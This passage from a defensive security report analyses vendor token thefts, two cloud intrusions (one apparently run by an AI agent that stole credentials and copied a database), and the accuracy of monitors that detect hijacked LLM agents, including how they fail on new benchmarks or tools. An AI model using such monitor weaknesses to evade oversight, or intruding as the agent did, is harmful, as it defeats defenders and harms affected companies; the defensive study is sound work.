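| Sequence analysis | Alert if one connection counts the records, exports them and deletes the export job | The theft may be over before the last step triggers the alert |
| Check of a tool call against the task | Alert if the agent emails an address that is neither on the order nor in the employee's request | A vague task fits almost any call |

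Decoys are an unusually good basis for fixed rules. A canary token is a fake credential that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it is suspicious, though it detects only intruders who find it and try it. Grafana Labs' *lessons from a security incident* describes an investigation that began with a canary alert and traced an intruder's access to credentials in the company's build system.

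Checks on what a tool returns can be similarly precise. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests a check that compares each result with the forms the tool can produce. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the cases in which Dubey inserted corrupted content, nearly always within one step. Dubey studied failures, so the check may catch a different share of deliberate attacks.

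### Whether the three vendor thefts were visible in time

At Cloudflare, the thief who stole Drift's tokens first logged in four and a half days before exporting the support cases. Known indicators could not have exposed the thief in time, because Larsen and colleagues published the thief's IP addresses on 26 August 2025, eight days after the last known thefts. A fixed alert on Drift logins from outside the vendor's own addresses could have worked, since Okta notes that those addresses were available before the attack. The alert would have needed Drift's exact address ranges, because the thief's first address belonged to AWS, where Drift also had systems, and a rule that accepted any AWS address would have missed that login.

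Sequence analysis could also have given days of warning. Cloudflare's timeline shows that the thief requested a list of every type of record one second after logging in. By 14 August, three days before the export, the thief had also counted the accounts, contacts and users. A website chat tool would seldom need to make these requests.

Other Drift customers had much less time to respond. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes what the security company Darktrace recorded at two of its customers. At one of them, on 18 August, the thief logged in, queried the support cases, started an export job and sent a deletion request, all within a minute. Darktrace's software raised alerts and suggested disabling the account, but the customer's settings required a person to confirm that step.

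Foulger does not report whether anyone confirmed the suggestion. It came after both the login and the deletion request, so even an automatic response might have been too late to stop the data from leaving. Disabling the account at login would have been faster, but a rule that acts on so little evidence would also disable more accounts by mistake.

On 19 April 2026, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application as the indicator for the Vercel breach. By then, the attacker had already read customers' environment variables.

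A baseline rule might have caught the variable reads. Trend Micro suggests watching for reads that don't fit the normal pattern of deployments, especially those by a person's account instead of a service. Vercel had suitable records, because it later searched its logs of variable reads and network requests and found more compromised accounts, as well as some that it attributes to unrelated attacks. Vercel's bulletin does not give the time of the first read, so outsiders cannot tell how much warning the rule would have given.

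Composio's customers had the least chance of seeing the theft themselves. Composio published the attacker's addresses almost 29 hours after the end of the period it told customers to check. Hyperagent learned from Composio that the breach affected some Hyperagent users' tokens. Mintlify, a software documentation company, also heard from Composio and found no signs of compromise in its own systems. That finding is weak reassurance about the tokens, since a thief can use them at other services without entering the customer's systems, and the relevant records would be at those services.

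Composio itself had better signals, because the attacker tried many exploits before getting in and later registered malicious tools. An alert on any tool registered outside the normal release process could have exposed the attacker before they ran code in the sandbox, but Composio's bulletin gives no times for these steps.

### Two intrusions that took minutes

Sysdig, a company that sells cloud monitoring, has published two cases in which the intruder appears to have used AI. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack on an AWS account on 28 November 2025. The intruder found valid credentials in public storage buckets that held data for AI models. The credentials included permission to change the code of an existing program that ran with an administrator's role. Eight minutes after stealing them, the intruder had administrator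 access.

The intruder went on to use six roles and five user accounts. Sysdig counts these as 19 identities because it counts each of the 14 sessions under those roles separately. The intruder checked whether the account logged prompts, found that it did not, and called nine models through Bedrock. CloudTrail can still record such calls, though without the prompts, and Brucato and Clark recommend an alert when someone calls a model that nobody in the account normally uses.

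A configuration review could have found the public buckets, the keys in them and the program's administrator role before the attack. Monitoring could have caught the first change to the program's code. The intruder changed the code three times before succeeding, so an alert on the first change would have come only minutes before the intruder gained administrator access. Sysdig lists its own rules that match these steps but does not say when any alert fired, so the case does not show that monitoring would have stopped the intruder.

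Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, reports an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that Sysdig attributes to an AI agent choosing its actions as it went. The intrusion began at an internet-exposed marimo programming notebook with a known flaw. The intruder took cloud credentials from the machine running the notebook, used them to retrieve a login key for an internal server, and copied a database from that server.

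The attribution to an agent is inferred from the commands. One command included a planning note, and the intruder requested database tables by name despite having no evidence of which application the database belonged to. Clark argues that a prepared script would not have behaved this way.

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the article's timeline runs for 69 minutes. The text also says the intruder used the cloud credentials four minutes after taking them, while the timeline shows a gap of about 62 minutes. If the timeline is right, an alert on the notebook would have given defenders an hour to cancel the credentials. An alert on the credentials' first use in AWS would have left four minutes before the intruder reached the internal server.

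### What this means for alerts that wait for a person

| Case | Warning time before the theft | Length of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, at Cloudflare | Four and a half days from the first login | 3 minutes 22 seconds |
| Drift, at Darktrace's second customer | Seconds | Under a minute, including the login |
| Sysdig, November 2025 | Eight minutes from stolen credentials to administrator access | Not published |
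| Sysdig, May 2026 | 67 minutes from the first connection to the internal server login | Under two minutes |

An analyst who looked at every alert within 15 minutes, day and night, would have been in time at Cloudflare if the alert came on the first login, but not if it came on the export. In the May case, only an alert from the notebook would have been early enough. In the November case, the intruder would already have been an administrator by the time the analyst looked, and at Darktrace's customer no alert would have been early enough.

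Alerts that rely on a human response should therefore cover early steps, such as a login from a new address or the first use of a key. The first response to exports, deletions and new administrator keys has to be automatic. Hiring faster analysts would help less. If the alert came when the copying began, cutting the wait from 15 minutes to five would still be too slow for three of the thefts in the table.

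Trend Micro adds that companies may have set their alert thresholds using older attacks by slower, human intruders. Clark expects agents to leave a different trace at every target and recommends detection rules based on what the intruder is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database. These rules would also apply to human intruders, so a company can adopt them without determining who or what carried out either attack.

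### How accurate agent monitors are

Two 2026 studies report detection and false-alarm rates for attacks on agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set, based on the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The tests used recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark and synthetic sessions from the AgentDrift benchmark.

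In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on the text of tool calls and their results. The table shows how one of them performed on two further benchmarks.

| Detector | Benchmark | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
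| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| Zavrak's classifier | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak's classifier | ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck detected almost the same share of attacks on both benchmarks, but its false-alarm rate was about eight times as high on AgentDrift. This may be partly because 27% of AgentDrift's harmless sessions are deliberately hard cases. A company can't know in advance which benchmark its work resembles, so it should measure false alarms on its own sessions before relying on either figure. Both studies scored sessions after they had finished, so these are rates for finding attacks afterwards.

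Detectors trained on one benchmark did even worse when tested on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained five on AgentDrift and found that none could distinguish attacked from harmless AgentDojo sessions better than chance. One had been nearly perfect when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but it had largely learned to recognise the benchmark's fixed attack phrases, which a real attacker has no reason to use.

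Changes to an agent can also raise a detector's false-alarm rate. One detector's rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% when the researchers hid all the tool names it had learned, to imitate a new set of tools. *CURA* (2026), a study of failures in agents that operate computers, found that false alarms tripled when its monitor kept the same threshold but the agent used a more advanced model. A company should therefore recheck its alert thresholds whenever it changes an agent's model or tools.

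Detectors also need the content of tool calls. In Zavrak's tests, a classifier given only tool names, response lengths and a coded form of the arguments scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One given the text scored 0.917. The hidden arguments in Amazon's gateway records are therefore a problem for detection as well as for later investigation.

A high detection rate is little evidence that a monitor works unless its false-alarm rate is much lower. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), language models judged which of an agent's decisions its user should be told about. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the decisions the user should have been told about and 88% of the others, so its flags barely distinguished between the two.

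Training a model specifically for monitoring can reduce false alarms. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 raised false alarms on 85.8% of safe runs by teams of agents, compared with 2.37% for a small model trained for the task. That study covered ordinary failures, and the poor transfer between AgentDrift and AgentDojo is a reason to test any trained monitor on the company's own sessions.

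### The cloud providers' own detectors

Amazon GuardDuty, Microsoft Defender for Cloud and Google's Security Command Center all offer alerts about AI workloads. None of the studies above tested them, and no independent test appears to have measured their detection and false-alarm rates for attacks against agents. The Sysdig and Darktrace reports do not establish these rates for their own products either, because each company chose which incidents to describe and neither reported how many attacks were missed or how many alerts were false.

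A customer can run a small test by carrying out harmless versions of the steps it fears, such as creating an unneeded administrator key in a test account. The result will be rough, because even if the product catches all 20 trials, its true detection rate for such steps could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. To judge false alarms, the customer can count a month's alerts and record how many were real.

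### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and ten of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs ten or eleven people working eight-hour days.

Improving the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 9%, with about 100 false alerts remaining.

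Published tests can understate the share of alerts that would be false in practice because they contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 32% of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be real at the detection and false-alarm rates it had with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo, and about 5% at its rates on AgentDrift. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows the same effect for ordinary failures. With a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of its detector's flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

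Grouping calls by session can help or hurt. Suppose each session has 20 calls, which makes 50,000 sessions a day, and the ten malicious calls fall in two sessions, five in each:

| What triggers an alert | False alerts | True alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged call | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| A session with at least one flag | 990 | 2 | 0.2% |
| A session with at least two flags, if false flags are scattered at random | 9 | 2 | 18% |
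| A session with at least two flags, if false flags come in groups of five | 200 | 2 | 1% |

If false flags are scattered across sessions, merging each session's flags into one alert barely reduces the review work, because few sessions have more than one. Requiring two flags before raising an alert then works far better. But false flags are rarely independent, since whatever triggers one may trigger another in the same session.

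*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured how flags cluster within sessions. With a detector set to flag 5% of calls, 59% of sessions had at least one flag, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. The rate per call therefore does not determine the share of sessions flagged, so a company has to set its threshold by counting flagged sessions in its own records.

A two-flag rule also misses a theft that takes only one malicious call. Calls that can do serious harm alone, such as exporting a whole table, need their own alert.

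Monitoring fewer calls is often the better way to reduce false alerts. Suppose only 20,000 of the million calls can send data outside the company, and all ten malicious calls are among them. The same detector would then raise about 20 false alerts and 10 true ones, few enough for two people to check in a morning. The company would need other controls for malicious calls that only read or delete data.

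### Alerting and blocking

Okta's IP address restriction blocked the stolen Drift token without anyone having to respond. Okta found the attempts to use the token only when it searched its logs after hearing about the breach. An alert about connections from unapproved addresses would have worked only if someone had read it and acted before the thief finished. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't set such restrictions because the work is manual and requires information from every vendor.

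Blocking disrupts legitimate work when the rule is often wrong. In the example with a million calls, blocking every flagged call would refuse about 1,000 legitimate ones a day. In *CURA*, stopping every flagged task reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 80.3% to 72.3%. Handing the flagged tasks to a stronger system avoided that loss.

The choice of response should depend on how often the detection rule is wrong and how easily someone can undo the response. Almost no legitimate work involves using a decoy credential, or a vendor's token from an address the vendor does not use, so blocking is reasonable for both. A departure from a baseline is weaker evidence. It can justify pausing one session or holding its outgoing mail until someone has checked, but not shutting down the whole support desk.

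Companies can also let monitoring software disable integrations' accounts automatically while still requiring confirmation before it disables employees' accounts. Darktrace's customer could have done this with the Drift account. A mistake would have interrupted a sales chat tool for an hour or so, a small loss compared with a stolen customer database.

Automatic containment has to cover every identity the intruder has reached. In Sysdig's November case, disabling the first stolen key would have left the intruder with several roles and users, including a new administrator account. The response should also suspend any keys and accounts the suspect identity created and end any sessions it started.

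All of this works only if the misuse looks different from normal work. If it does not, there may be no alert and nothing to block, and the loss depends on how much the identity could access.

A cap on volume helps even then, because it limits everyone equally. Suppose the support mailbox holds 100,000 messages and the AI assistant has never read more than 500 in an hour. With a limit of 1,000 an hour, a thief with the assistant's token would need more than four days to copy the mailbox. Even if an alert went unread over a weekend, a person could still respond before the thief had copied everything.
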